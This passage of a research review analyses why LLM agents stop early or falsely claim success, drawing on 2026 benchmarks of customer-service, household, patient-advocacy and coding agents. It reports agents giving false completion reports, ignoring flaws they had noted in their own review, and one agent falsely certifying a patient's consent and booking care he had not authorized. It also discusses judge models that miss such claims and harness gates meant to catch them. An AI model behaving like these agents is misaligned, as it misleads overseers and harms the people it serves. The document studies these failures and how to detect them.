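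The models are much older (GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder), so the rates are weak evidence about current agents. Advani also had to leave out two of the four agent designs because they recorded "success" whenever they finished, whatever the result. In the other two designs, 1,879 failed runs contained an explicit verdict, and the verdict was "success" in 1,425 of them (75.8%).

False claims made up 88.2% of these failures on the easiest tasks, 76.0% on tasks of medium difficulty and 70.1% on the hardest. On the easiest tasks, runs with false claims were also shorter than honest failures, averaging 23 calls to the apps against 37, which would fit agents taking less care over easy work. On the hardest tasks, runs with false claims were longer, averaging 51 calls against 34, so the agents there hadn't simply given up quickly.

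The trend in the rates could also arise if the agent were equally careful on easy and hard tasks. If an agent makes an error in each of 100 runs and notices half of the errors regardless of difficulty, the other 50 runs end in false claims. On easy tasks, it might repair 43 of the errors it notices and admit the other 7, so 50 of its 57 failures (88%) end in false claims. On hard tasks, it might repair only 29 and admit 21, so the share is 50 of 71 (70%). An agent that gets better at repairing the errors it notices will therefore have a higher share of false claims among its failures, even if the number of false claims stays the same.

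The call sequences show that false claims tended to follow runs in which the agent read a lot of data, such as lists of payments or liked songs, and changed little. In honest failures, the agent more often tried repeatedly to change something, such as placing the same order two or three times. An error when placing an order is evidence of failure, which an agent that only reads data may never see. This again makes an uncorrected mistake a plausible explanation for the false claims.

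### Why judge models miss false claims

In ordinary use, people rarely have a prepared answer to compare with the agent's claim. A common substitute is a judge model, a language model that reads the record of a run and decides whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five judge models on 295 of the customer-service runs.

Advani scored each judge by the chance that it finds a randomly chosen false claim more suspicious than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. No judge scored above 0.64 under any of the instructions Advani tried, including a checklist and a turn-by-turn review of the run. GPT-4o scored 0.49 when it read the whole record. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved only from 0.58 to 0.63 when it had the full task specification, including the actions the agent should have taken.

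Advani's explanation is that the judges treat confident language as evidence of success. They rated runs where the agent falsely claimed success as more likely to have succeeded than runs where it admitted failure, although all of these runs had failed. This is partly reasonable, since an agent's admission is good evidence that it failed. In a more direct test, GPT-4o rewrote only the closing messages, turning honest admissions into confident reports of success. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged the edited records, and each changed its verdict in 11 of 45 cases.

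Confident wording alone therefore misled the judges about a quarter of the time. It can't fully explain their errors, because they hardly improved when Advani removed it. The best score was 0.64 without the closing message and 0.61 without any of the agent's own prose. To do better, a judge would have to work out which changes the customer's request required and look for each one in the tool results, as the agent should have done before closing the case.

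Judges did no better on AppWorld, where they tended to take a long series of calls as a sign of success. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged less accurately when Advani reminded it that an agent that only reads data can't change anything. Those judges saw which calls the agent made but not what the calls returned, so they had less information than a person reading a full log.

Advani trained a far simpler program, a classifier based on the words and word pairs that occur in successful runs and in false claims, and it did much better. It scored 0.83 on customer-service tasks that were not in its training data. A company with time to review a tenth of all runs would find 72% of the false claims using the classifier and 13% using the best judge, although half of the runs the classifier flagged would be false alarms. The classifier worked almost as well without the closing message, so runs that end in false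 claims already differ from real successes before the agent makes its claim. These differences show that a program trained on known outcomes could detect a problem, but they don't establish that the agent had noticed one.

Access to the finished work may help judges more than better instructions do. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, studied agents that carry out scientific projects and built a judge that can open the code, data and logs from a run. On 50 expert-labelled runs, this judge's agreement with the experts (kappa) was 0.75, compared with 0.53 for a judge model that read only the transcript. The better judge also followed detailed rules, and the researchers had refined their categories on the same 50 runs, so file access isn't the only possible reason for the gain.

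If a developer trains a model with a judge that scores confident closings higher, false claims will receive higher rewards than honest admissions. Approval seeking is therefore a serious possible explanation, but Advani's results don't show that the eight model families learned their behaviour this way.

### Separate scores for the result and the report

Advani used runs that other people had collected, but Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, built a benchmark, VIGIL, to measure the agent's final report separately from its work. In VIGIL, a model controls a body in a simulated house. At each step, it gets one first-person image and can move, look up or down, click on an object to act on it, or submit its final report. It keeps a text record of up to 20 earlier turns but no earlier images, and it gets no feedback on whether an action has worked.

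The agent can end a run only by submitting the report. Otherwise, the harness ends it after too many invalid actions or at a limit of 5 to 40 steps, depending on the task. VIGIL therefore distinguishes runs the agent ended from runs the harness ended.

The 1,000 episodes divide equally among eight kinds of task. Some test a single ability, such as approaching an object in view or finding one that is out of view. In one of these, the agent only has to report whether an appliance is on or off, or open or closed. Others combine several abilities, such as finding a fridge and opening it, or clearing an obstacle before reaching something.

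Each episode gets one score for whether the house ended in the required state and a second that also requires a correct closing report. Chen and colleagues compared 20 models and analysed ten of them in more detail. The table gives results for five of these ten, in percent, to show how far the two scores can differ. The last two columns give the share of episodes in which the agent submitted a report of any kind.

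| Model | Required state reached | State reached and correctly reported | Reported, when state not reached | Reported, when state reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7 | 56.4 | 57.4 | 99.3 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4 | 37.1 | 61.1 | 95.8 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9 | 17.4 | 14.1 | 49.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2 | 24.7 | 85.7 | 98.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2 | 21.1 | 91.7 | 94.0 |

Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B completed almost the same share of tasks, but when their final reports also counted, Doubao scored 37.1% and InternVL 17.4%. InternVL often kept going after it had finished, the opposite of stopping early. It reached the required state in 399 episodes but never reported in 201 of them, mostly because it kept moving around the house until it ran out of steps. When any of the ten models reported correctly, it did so within about one or two steps of reaching the goal. There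 is therefore little sign that agents carefully checked their finished work.

A model's reports can be unreliable even when its two scores are close. Claude Sonnet 4 scored only about four points lower on the stricter measure, but 69.9% of its episodes ended in a false report. The stricter measure rewards true claims of success but doesn't penalize false ones, so a model that always claims success will rarely miss a point it could have earned. Chen and colleagues calculated that InternVL's score would have risen from 17.4% to 29.1% if every run had ended with a claim of success.

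Reasoning before acting had mixed effects here too. Chen and colleagues tested an ordinary version and a "thinking" version of Qwen3-VL-32B. The thinking version reached the required state less often but scored higher when its closing report counted, because it failed to report finished work only 21 times, compared with 166 for the ordinary version. It also falsely claimed success 260 times, compared with 153. It seems to have reported success more readily whether or not the task was complete.

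### Claims of success at zero progress

Agents in VIGIL could report failure, but some hardly ever did. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed the goal in 423 episodes and submitted a report in about 243 of them. It claimed success in 225 of those reports. Claude Sonnet 4 claimed success in 650 of the about 686 reports it submitted after missing the goal.

Across the ten models, 65–88% of false success reports came when the agent had made no progress. VIGIL's evaluator scores progress from 0 to 1, using measures such as the distance to the target, the object's state and whether the agent has clicked on the right thing. A score of zero means none of these had improved since the start. False claims with progress above 0.75 were rare or absent for every model.

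These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that agents know how much they have done and settle for partial work that seems good enough. If they did, we would expect them to leave partial work behind and to make false claims most often when the task is nearly complete. An agent that claims success with nothing done is more likely to have misjudged the situation.

However, the progress rating is based on the actual state of the house, which the agent sees only through images. Suppose the task is to open a fridge, and the agent clicks on the door from three metres away. VIGIL allows interaction only within 1.5 metres, so the door stays shut, but the agent gets no message that the click failed. In the next image, the door is small and partly in shadow. If the agent estimates a 0.70 chance that the door is open and requires only 0.65, it stops. It is satisficing, but it is also mistaken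 about the door, and it has made no progress. The evidence therefore counts against the idea that agents knowingly accept partial work, but not against the idea that they apply a modest standard to a bad estimate.

Clicks from too far away can explain only some of the false claims. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 0.18 such attempts per episode and 0.65 false claims of success. Agents can also misjudge a scene without acting on it. In one episode, the agent had to report whether a microwave was open or closed, and the microwave was closed and in full view. Doubao-Seed-1.8 reported that it was open. Claude Sonnet 4 turned away from it, mistook another object for a microwave, and reported on that. An agent can't leave this kind of task half done, but the ten models still lost between 5 and 31 points on such tasks when their reports counted.

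How much zero progress means also depends on the kind of task. If the agent has to click on a named object, clicking the wrong one earns nothing, however similar the two look. The overall figure of 65–88% combines tasks that allow partial progress with tasks that allow almost none.

Chen and colleagues offer a second reading, in which the agent treats the report as a default way out and submits it regardless of what it has seen. You can't tell this apart from an honest misjudgement in a single VIGIL run, but the rates in the table offer some evidence. Claude Sonnet 4 submitted a report in 92% of the episodes where it missed the goal and 94% of those where it reached it. Its decision to close was almost unrelated to the result, which fits either a habit or beliefs that had almost nothing to do with the true state of the house. Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a report in 57% of episodes when it missed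 the goal and 99% when it reached it, so its decision did depend on the state of the house, though it was still often wrong.

Another result suggests that an explicitly stated standard had little influence. VIGIL's instructions included warnings not to report success merely because an object was visible or the agent had attempted an action. Chen and colleagues deleted two such warnings and retested 20 versions of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. No version's stricter score changed by more than 4.8 points. A larger change would have been likely if these agents had been taking their aspiration level from the instructions. The comparison did not include Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-5.4, which frequently made false reports.

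### What feedback repaired

Chen and colleagues also gave the agents two extra signals after each action. One showed whether the agent had tried to use an object from too far away, and the other showed whether something had blocked its path. Neither signal showed whether the task was complete.

Four of the ten models improved greatly. The share of episodes in which Gemini 3.1 Pro got the house into the required state rose by 13.9 percentage points, and the share in which it also reported this correctly rose by 13.0 points. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and Qwen3.5-27B improved by similar amounts. Qwen3.6-27B gained 8.0 points on the first measure and 12.1 on the second, so it also reported more of its finished tasks correctly. These models had mainly been failing to reach the goal, and when the signals helped them reach it, they usually reported it.

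Claude Sonnet 4 reacted differently. Its false reports fell by 23 percentage points, and its average run grew from 6.8 steps to 10.8. The share of episodes that it both completed and reported correctly rose by only 0.9 points, while the share in which it never submitted a report rose by 8.5 points. Apparently, it had made many of its false claims because it didn't know that an action had failed. Once it knew, it kept working but usually couldn't finish the task.

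However, most of its false reports remained after the change. GPT-5.4's false reports fell by only 3.6 points and still occurred in more than half of its episodes. This doesn't show that these agents knew they had failed, because the signals cover only two kinds of error. For example, neither signal warns an agent that it has walked up to the wrong microwave.

At the other extreme, InternVL3.5-38B ran into obstacles much less often with the signals, 7.4 times per episode instead of 11.9, but it still failed to report when it should have. Difficulty getting around the house therefore doesn't explain its failure to report.

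Like other messages about progress, these signals both correct the agent's belief and give it guidance. "Too far away" also implies that the agent should move closer, so a model that resumes work may have been mistaken about having finished, or it may have needed the hint.

### Research agents that stop after the first stage

Scientific projects give agents many more places to stop. Fei and colleagues tested eight combinations of model and harness on 100 research tasks based on published papers. Each agent was supposed to work alone from the first idea to the final report. The researchers identified 45 kinds of failure in the 800 runs. One is premature termination, which they define as giving up or raising an error at the first sign of difficulty in carrying out the work.

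Their example is a run by the model qwen3.7-max that lasted four turns and about 65 seconds. The agent wrote a hypothesis and a way to test it, then said it was stopping after the first stage and was ready for the next instruction. It had run no experiments and produced no result. The run doesn't fit the definition very well, because the agent hadn't met any difficulty. It also wasn't a false completion claim, since the agent had completed the first stage and claimed nothing more.

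The closing words suggest that the agent expected somebody to reply. In another run, the same model started a long calculation in the background and asked what it should focus on next. Nobody was there to answer, so the message ended the run, as it would in OpenAI's Codex, and the harness killed the calculation. A habit of waiting for the user after each stage, or a mistaken belief that a user was present, explains both runs more easily than a low standard for research.

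Early stopping, tinkering with minor settings and sticking with a failed approach together accounted for about 3% of the failures that Fei and colleagues recorded. In the most common failure, which occurred in 660 of the 800 runs, the agent identified a serious flaw while reviewing its own work but delivered the report without correcting it.

In one of these projects, the agent compared a simple method of forecasting a building's heating and cooling load with a neural network and found that the simple method's error was 22.4% lower. But the neural network had barely learned anything, and the agent wrote in its own review that this made the main finding "uninterpretable". It could have retrained the network or added a basic comparison with one line of code, but it did neither, and the abstract still opened with the 22.4% advantage.

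A mistaken belief can't explain that report, since the agent had written down what was wrong. A low aspiration level could explain it, and so could approval seeking, if the agent expects a grader to reward a polished abstract. Another possible explanation is that the agent habitually writes a review because reports contain one, without treating it as a reason to change anything. Fei and colleagues favour a version of this last explanation, pointing out that nothing in the system makes the review lead to a revision.

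The agents also worked under fixed limits on time and text, and some may have stopped to avoid running out. The researchers didn't relate the failures to how much of either was left. The frequencies are uncertain too, because a judge model assigned the labels and the researchers published its accuracy only for all kinds of failure combined.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) introduced MAST, an influential list of the ways systems of several agents fail at programming and mathematics. MAST classifies failures from the record of a run and doesn't require a known correct answer. According to Fei and colleagues, it doesn't examine the files that agents produce, so it would miss a report that contradicts the agent's own data.

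### From rates to reasons

When the agent reports that the date bug is fixed, the shop's owner mainly wants to know how likely that report is to be false. That probability can be very different from the share of failures that end in a false claim, even when both are calculated from the same data.

The 616 false claims Advani found were 36% of all failures in customer service but only 6% of all runs. If every successful run ended with a claim of success, about 7% of success claims were false. Among the older AppWorld agents, roughly seven in ten runs that recorded "success" had actually failed. Success claims from current agents in a well-tested domain are evidently far more reliable, but one false claim in fourteen is still too many for a company that issues refunds without checking.

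Such rates help a company decide how much checking to pay for, but they are much less useful for working out how to stop the agent from making false claims. Advani's method correctly gives the same label to an airline agent that misread an error message as a confirmation and to one that understood the error but reported the refund anyway, but a clearer error message would help only with the first.

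## Experiments that change what the agent knows, or its budget or stopping rule

Experiments can reveal more than failure rates about why agents stop, because researchers can change one condition and see whether agents stop earlier or later. In studies from 2026, researchers gave agents a route to the goal, told them their budget, put a price on their actions, or didn't let them decide when to stop.

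### Patient-advocacy cases

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) contains 47 simulated cases, called worlds, in which an agent helps a patient get care that a clinician has recommended. In one of the real cases they are based on, a patient with two kinds of public health insurance needs a new walker. The advocate has to find out which plan pays, get a prescription, order the walker from a supplier, and get the patient's permission before acting. Expert advocates specified the required outcomes and prohibited actions for each case, and a program verified that every world has at least one safe way to achieve all the required outcomes.

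The agent starts with a short brief and a few contacts, and has to discover everything else by making calls, sending messages, filling in forms and waiting. A typical world has seven parties and six required outcomes. The agent may take up to 150 actions, and after each one the harness shows it the facts it has found and the number of actions left. To end the case, it calls a tool named "finish" and submits a summary. The harness never shows it the required outcomes, so an agent may leave one undone because it never learned that the case required it.

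Vasudevan and colleagues ran 14 models three times in every world, for a total of 1,974 runs. The agents reached all required outcomes in 921 runs. Of the 1,053 incomplete runs, 744 (71%) ended because the agent called "finish" before completing the required work. Another 219 reached the action limit, and the remaining 90 ended in other ways. The agents that stopped early had usually done part of the work. In only 3% of these runs, the agent performed no operations, such as placing an order.

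Models fell short in different ways. Gemini 3.7 Flash used about 46 actions per world, and all 87 of its incomplete runs ended before the 150-action limit, so a larger budget probably would not have helped it. Inkling used all 150 actions in 54% of its runs.

Reviewers who saw neither the model's name nor its score then read the closing summaries and found 717 clear claims of completion, of which 233 (32%) were false. Claude Opus 5 was right in 88% of its claims and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 30%. In another 34% of all summaries, the agents described some work as complete and some as unfinished. The first two reviewers often disagreed on how to label a summary (kappa 0.48), so these figures are less certain than Advani's for customer service.

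Since there were 233 clear false claims, at least two-thirds of the 744 early finishes must have ended without one. A mistaken belief that the whole case was complete doesn't easily explain those runs. The agent may have been stuck, been content with part of the work, or thought the rest was up to somebody else, such as a supplier who had promised to call back.

### A route to the goal

Vasudevan and colleagues next gave two models a verified route through each world. The strict-pass rate, the share of runs that reach every outcome without breaking a procedural rule, rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 44.0% to 97.2% for Muse Spark 1.2. Because a strict pass requires every outcome, completion must have risen too, from 38.3% to at least 91.5% for Gemini and from 52.5% to at least 97.2% for Muse Spark.

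They conclude that agents fail to finish mainly because they don't find the route. Agents did worse in worlds with longer routes (a rank correlation of −0.69), which seems to support this, but route length would matter under other explanations too. For example, an agent that always knew what to do next but had a 3% chance of closing the case after each step would complete 74% of ten-step cases and only 30% of forty-step cases.

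A route also changes more than the agent's knowledge of its next step. An agent about to close the case may learn from the remaining steps that nobody has ordered the walker, which corrects a mistaken belief. The route saves the agent planning and gives it a list to work through. The feedback signals in VIGIL were ambiguous in a similar way.

The three diagnostic experiments in *BABA-Bench* show that both models could do the work but were missing some kind of information. This favours the explanations that the agents were stuck or mistaken, but it doesn't separate the two. A useful control, which the experiments don't include, would be to give some agents only the list of required outcomes, with no instructions for achieving them. If those agents succeeded, the problem would have been that they misunderstood what the case required, whereas if they kept working but failed, it would have been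 that they didn't know how to achieve the outcomes.

The experiment weakens one version of the satisficing explanation. If these agents had stopped because of a fixed standard such as "most of the case is done", they should also have stopped partway along the route. A defender of satisficing could reply that the route made success easier and so raised the standard, as Simon's theory allows. They could also reply that the standard was always "everything I know the case requires", but then early stopping reflects how little the agent knew and isn't evidence that its goals are modest.

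### Less friction and less reasoning

Vasudevan and colleagues had added delays, deadlines and decoy contacts to make the worlds realistic, and in another experiment they removed this friction. If agents had been stopping to save effort, they should have completed more cases once each case took less work. Completion rose by 2.1 percentage points for Muse Spark and fell by 7.8 points for Gemini, and the strict-pass rate fell for both. With only 47 worlds, changes of this size could be partly due to chance, and some of the friction may have given agents useful information. Still, the results show no sign of the improvement expected if agents were saving effort.

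They also lowered the models' reasoning setting, which controls how much a model reasons before acting. The strict-pass rate fell from 29.8% to 10.6% for Gemini and from 44.0% to 17.0% for Muse Spark. Muse Spark mostly got worse at following procedure. Its completion rate fell only from 52.5% to 44.0%, but the share of its completed runs that followed the rules fell from 84% to 39%. Too little reasoning was evidently not the main reason it left cases unfinished.

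*Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (Oh and Lee, 2026) also found that reasoning matters, but that models do more of it than they need. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the model Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 43.0% of tasks with full reasoning and 13.2% with none. Oh and Lee then trained a separate component to stop the reasoning when continuing was unlikely to change the next action. With it, the model succeeded about as often (42.8%) and produced 42% less reasoning text.

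The component's training objective penalizes delay, as the cost-sensitive maximizer's rule does. Since so much of the model's thinking time could be saved, the model was evidently not following that rule when deciding how long to think. This doesn't show whether it follows the rule when deciding to end a run.

### Rule-breaking runs took longer

Agents might still skip procedure to save effort. Of the 921 runs in *BABA-Bench* that reached every outcome, 254 (28%) broke at least one rule. In 164 of these, the agent lacked a necessary permission, usually the patient's consent. An agent trying to finish sooner might well not ask for consent.

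However, the rule-breaking runs were longer than the valid ones, averaging 80 steps against 56. Some of that gap reflects difficulty, because agents broke a rule in 45% of completed runs in hard worlds and 11% in light ones. Vasudevan and colleagues therefore compared runs by the same model in the same world. The rule-breaking run was still six steps longer on average, and it was shorter in only a third of the 75 pairs. The first permission violation typically came 42% of the way through the run, so agents weren't running out of actions.

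An agent might skip a question to save one action and then spend ten dealing with the consequences, so total length can't rule out a shortcut that backfired. But in 68% of the combinations of model and world where an agent acted without permission, it did so in at least two of the three runs, which looks more like a recurring blind spot than an attempt to save effort.

In one world, the patient wants a mobility scooter. Claude Opus 5 got his permission to contact his primary care office. It then ticked a box certifying that he had reviewed when this permission would end and how to revoke it, though it had never raised either point with him. Later it cited the same consent when it booked him an appointment at a wheelchair clinic that he had not authorized. In all 16 runs that reached the outcomes in this world, the consent form contained a false statement.

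A satisficing agent whose standard included the appointment but not the consent would act like this, taking the first means that works. So would an agent that misunderstood how far the consent extended. Not knowing the rule is a weaker explanation, because agents read the benchmark's guide to consent in 76% of runs. Among nine models that Vasudevan and colleagues could compare, 29% of runs in which the agent had read the guide contained a violation, compared with 39% of runs in which it had not. Claude Opus 5 completed the most cases of any model (81.6%) but was far from the most careful, breaking a rule in 36% of the cases it completed.

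### A stated budget and a placebo

If an agent stops early to save scarce resources, it should matter whether it knows how scarce they are. Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, using agents that repair short Python programs. They capped the number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) that an agent could use. In the main experiment, the cap allowed about two attempts at a repair, and the model, qwen3-coder-30B, ran four times on each of 136 programs under each condition.

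Without the cap, the model repaired the program in 73.5% of runs. With a cap it didn't know about, it succeeded in 53.5%, and announcing the cap raised this to 57.9%. Nabi and colleagues also tested a placebo. They left the cap unannounced and instead added a sentence of similar length saying that the task was one of a batch of automated evaluations. The model then succeeded in 60.7% of runs, so telling it about the budget helped no more than adding an irrelevant sentence.

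In another condition, they stated a budget of 1,532 tokens but didn't enforce it. In 121 of 544 runs, the model continued until it reached a hidden ceiling of 40,000 tokens. This isn't strong evidence of persistence, because after every failed attempt the harness reported the number of tests passed and let the model try again. The model had little control over when the run ended and could save tokens mainly by writing less. The experiment is some evidence against the idea that agents ration a budget they know about, but it can't explain why agents stop early.

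If an unrelated placebo sentence can raise success by seven points, a researcher who tests a sentence about standards or progress has to compare it with a neutral sentence rather than with no added sentence. This sensitivity to unrelated wording fits the habit explanation. However, Nabi and colleagues tried only one placebo, and its mention of an evaluation may itself have had an effect.

### Searching on after the source has failed

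Some agents have the opposite problem and continue when they should stop. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) asked agents questions that each required two facts. The agents had a tool for searching ten paragraphs, and could take eight actions to find the facts and answer. In some runs, the search tool returned only paragraphs about other subjects. In others, it recovered after one, two or three failures, so an agent that gave up at the first useless result would also do badly.

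After each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the copy whether that result was useful or useless, so the question never appeared in the original run. Every model whose judgments they recorded called the failing tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. But after five such judgments in a row, five of the seven agents answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered only one of them unprompted. When the researchers made it answer, it got 114 right.

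A mistaken belief about the results can't explain this. The agents might still have expected further searching to help, so the researchers also asked them to estimate their chance of success if they answered now and if they continued. Llama-3.1-8B reported a higher chance from answering now at 595 points, but it answered at only 32 of them.

To find out what did make agents answer, Zhang and colleagues compared runs at the same step. After four results, for example, an agent might have judged all four useless in one run, and in another judged the latest useless but an earlier one useful. The researchers subtracted the chance of answering in the second kind of run from the chance in the first. The difference is positive if agents give up because failures have accumulated, zero if they answer at a set time, and negative if they answer because they have found something.

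They then changed the instructions or the harness in several ways. The table shows the difference for four open-weight models under each condition. They did not test Qwen3-32B with a running count.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | −0.11 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Permission to answer from memory | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.32 | +0.01 |
| Permission and a stated budget | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
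| Permission and a stated stopping rule | −0.31 | +0.09 | −0.18 | +0.08 |
| Permission, budget and a price per action | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.19 | +0.09 |
| Running count of useless results | −0.24 | −0.14 | −0.15 | |
| Enforced stopping rule | +0.33 | +0.37 | +0.33 | +0.33 |

Letting the models answer from memory barely changed how often Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B succeeded. It made Qwen3-8B stop earlier, but often too early. When the tool was going to recover after three failures, Qwen3-8B answered 55% of questions before seeing any real result.

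The three smaller models did answer when they were given a stated budget, a counter and a warning that an unanswered question counts as wrong. But when the tool was failing, 51–79% of their answers came on the last action. Doubling the budget moved the typical answer from the eighth action to the sixteenth. The agents made about twice as many searches but were no more successful.

The stated rule was to answer after five useless results in a row. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B followed it in part, while the other two models answered early regardless of how they had judged the results. Agents also failed to act on a running count of their own judgments, so losing count doesn't explain why they didn't fully follow the rule.

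Under the enforced rule, after five consecutive results that the agent had judged useless, the harness allowed it only to answer. The positive differences in the last row of the table follow almost automatically from this design. It is more informative that success rose for all four open-weight models and for Claude Haiku 4.5, which went from 50.1% to 59.8% across all tool conditions. The stopping point also stayed at the same action when the budget doubled. The agents' judgments were good enough to act on, but the agents rarely did so unless forced.

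Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model whose unprompted stopping partly followed the evidence, but it still used its whole budget on 45% of the questions where the enforced rule would have stopped it. The threshold of five suited this experiment because, whenever the tool recovered, it did so after at most three failures. With a real search engine, the right threshold would be harder to choose.

### Why these stops don't fit a fixed standard

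A satisficer with a fixed aspiration level stops when its best answer so far reaches that level. A failing search tool doesn't improve the answer, so the agent should answer from memory immediately if that answer is good enough, and otherwise search until the harness cuts it off. A fixed level doesn't explain why an agent would answer at the eighth action under one budget and the sixteenth under another, because a later deadline doesn't change the quality of the answer. We could account for the difference by assuming that a satisficer submits whatever it has at the last moment, but then the deadline, rather than the aspiration level, would determine when it stops.

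A falling aspiration level doesn't fit the results much better. Simon's searcher lowers its standard after repeated failures, so it should give up after roughly the same number of failures under both budgets. It should also be more likely to answer after an unbroken series of failures than after a series that includes a success, at least if that success didn't bring its answer up to the standard. Only the enforced rule produced both patterns.

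When told its budget, Qwen3-32B typically answered around the sixth action, and it did so just as often after only useless results as after finding something useful. This is equally hard to reconcile with a fixed standard. A useful result should bring the agent's answer closer to any given standard, so a satisficer should answer more often after finding one.

The unaided agents' slightly negative differences, however, do fit a satisficer that answers when it finds something useful and otherwise keeps looking because nothing meets its standard, as in Shinriki and colleagues' simulations. This experiment therefore doesn't rule out satisficing in general, but the standard would have to be too high, whereas people suspect it is too low when an agent stops early.

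A maximizer could also have good reason to wait for the deadline, since another search might help and takes nothing off the score. The researchers tested this by taking 0.05 off the score for each action, with a correct answer worth 1. The smaller models still waited for the deadline. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered on almost every question whatever the evidence, and Qwen3-32B stopped partly on the basis of its judgments. Neither stopping rule fits the smaller models' behaviour well. A habit of answering, cued by the last tick of a counter, explains it better. The larger models do respond to a penalty per action, so they may still be following the maximizer's rule.

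### Acting without a task

Habit would be a more plausible cause if agents chose their actions from context even when they had no goal. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) took points midway through runs and replaced the task description with "xxxx". They kept the earlier actions and the current observation, and told the agent it could ask for clarification. GPT-5.6 Sol still took an action in 81.3% of cases in a simulated household, 36.7% in a set of science tasks and 94.6% in the online shop.

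The agents acted most readily when the situation suggested an obvious next step. In the household, GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 99.7% of responses when the next step was obvious, such as when it was holding an object in front of a cupboard, but in only 28.9% when it still had to choose an object or a destination. In the shop, once the agent has selected every option for a product, the obvious next step is to buy it. Buying ends the task, so an agent may end a run because the page looks ready for purchase, without checking that it has the right product.

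Training can strengthen this tendency. Liu and colleagues trained models on records of successful runs, then gave them a new task where the recorded action was wrong. In most settings, later versions of the models repeated the recorded action more often than earlier ones. One model correctly restated that two phones belonged in the safe, but then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

These results make the habit explanation more credible, but they don't prove that it accounts for early stopping. The researchers mostly studied actions in the middle of a task. Also, an agent with no instructions may be guessing sensibly from what it was already doing. That explanation fits the result with the phones less well, because the model had the new task and could repeat it.

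### When the agent can't end the run

If an agent stops because its standard is too low, making it continue should help, provided it can do the rest of the work. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied tasks with a countable goal, such as finding 50 different files that match a description. They define *quantitative goal persistence* as continuing until an outside check confirms the required number. The individual items are fairly easy, so an agent that fails is more likely to have lost track or given up than to lack the skill.

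They compared three versions of the harness. The standard version let the agent end the run whenever it chose. The second version, a *verifier gate*, blocked any attempt to finish or to ask the user while the count was below the target, and told the agent so. The third version had the gate and also tracked progress. It removed duplicate submissions, moved repeated searches on to new pages and submitted suitable files that the agent had already seen.

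In one of the two agent programs tested, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 6 of 36 runs with the standard harness. It stopped early in 21 and ran out of steps in 9. The gate made early stopping impossible, but successes rose only to 8. The agent often used the extra time to resubmit files, and its duplicate rate rose from 66% to 74%. With progress tracking, it succeeded in 28 runs.

In the other agent program, the gate helped the same model more, raising successes from 11 to 17, and progress tracking raised them to 25. The agent must therefore have stopped early on some tasks it could have finished. The gate both sent a message correcting the agent's belief and left it no choice but to continue, so we can't tell which of these made it continue.

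The gate helped less in tasks made up of small pieces of work, such as correcting a record and running a check on it. None of the three GPT models completed any of these tasks with either the standard harness or the gate. In one program, GPT-5.4 stopped early in 11 of 24 runs with the standard harness and ran out of steps in all 24 with the gate. The gate raised GPT-4.1's average from 0.9 to 2.4 accepted items per run, but the model never reached the target. Agents succeeded in 25–50% of runs when a version of the harness directed them back to the next unfinished item. The tasks were also feasible without that help, since GPT-5.4 completed over 40% of them in programs with a general memory system.

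These results weaken the case for a low aspiration level as the main explanation. An agent with a low standard but a clear idea of what remained should have done the remaining work once it was prevented from stopping. The results also weaken the idea that agents stop only because they think they are done, since the gate reported that they weren't. The explanation that fits best is that agents can't find the next step, if that includes losing track of which steps are complete. This fits the large gain from progress tracking, although the harness was then doing part of the agent's job.

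More capable coding products had a milder form of the same problem. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 each found 50 files in seven of nine tasks, but 100 files in only three of nine. The instructions were to continue until the verified count reached the target, and the agents could run a command to see that count at any time. Adding a detailed checklist to the instructions didn't change the number of successes. The agents' average counts remained high at the larger target, so they did much of the work but fell short. Since they had the target and could check the true count, ignorance of the standard is a poor explanation for the shortfall.

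### Gates as a remedy for false claims

A gate that checks the work can be worthwhile even if it doesn't get the work done, because it can turn a false completion claim into a visible failure. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes a harness in which a check examines the files and records whether the work passes, fails, or can't be assessed. The verdict doesn't depend on what the agent says. One test pairs an agent that always claims completion with a check that never passes the work, and the run must halt without ever counting as done. The harness keeps the record of verdicts outside the agent's workspace, so the agent can't edit it.

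*Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for agents that run without supervision. The harness stores the state of the work outside the model and divides the job into stages with checks between them. This is meant to make it impossible for the agent to claim success without verification. Such guarantees depend on the quality of the checks. In the shop with the date bug, a check that ran only the invoice test would have approved the original run, even though two of the three files were still broken.

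When no simple program can check the work, some developers use another model to decide whether the agent is done. The coding tool OpenHands has a feature called *Goal Completion Loop*, which uses a judge model after each run to look for evidence that the objective is complete, such as file contents or test results. This is stricter than relying on the agent's own opinion, but the judge still works from the transcript, as did the judges that performed poorly in Advani's tests.

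## What developers report from long-running coding agents

A coding agent that builds a whole application can work for hours and produce more text than fits in its *context window*, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, have both described in detail how such agents stop too early and what their engineers did about it.

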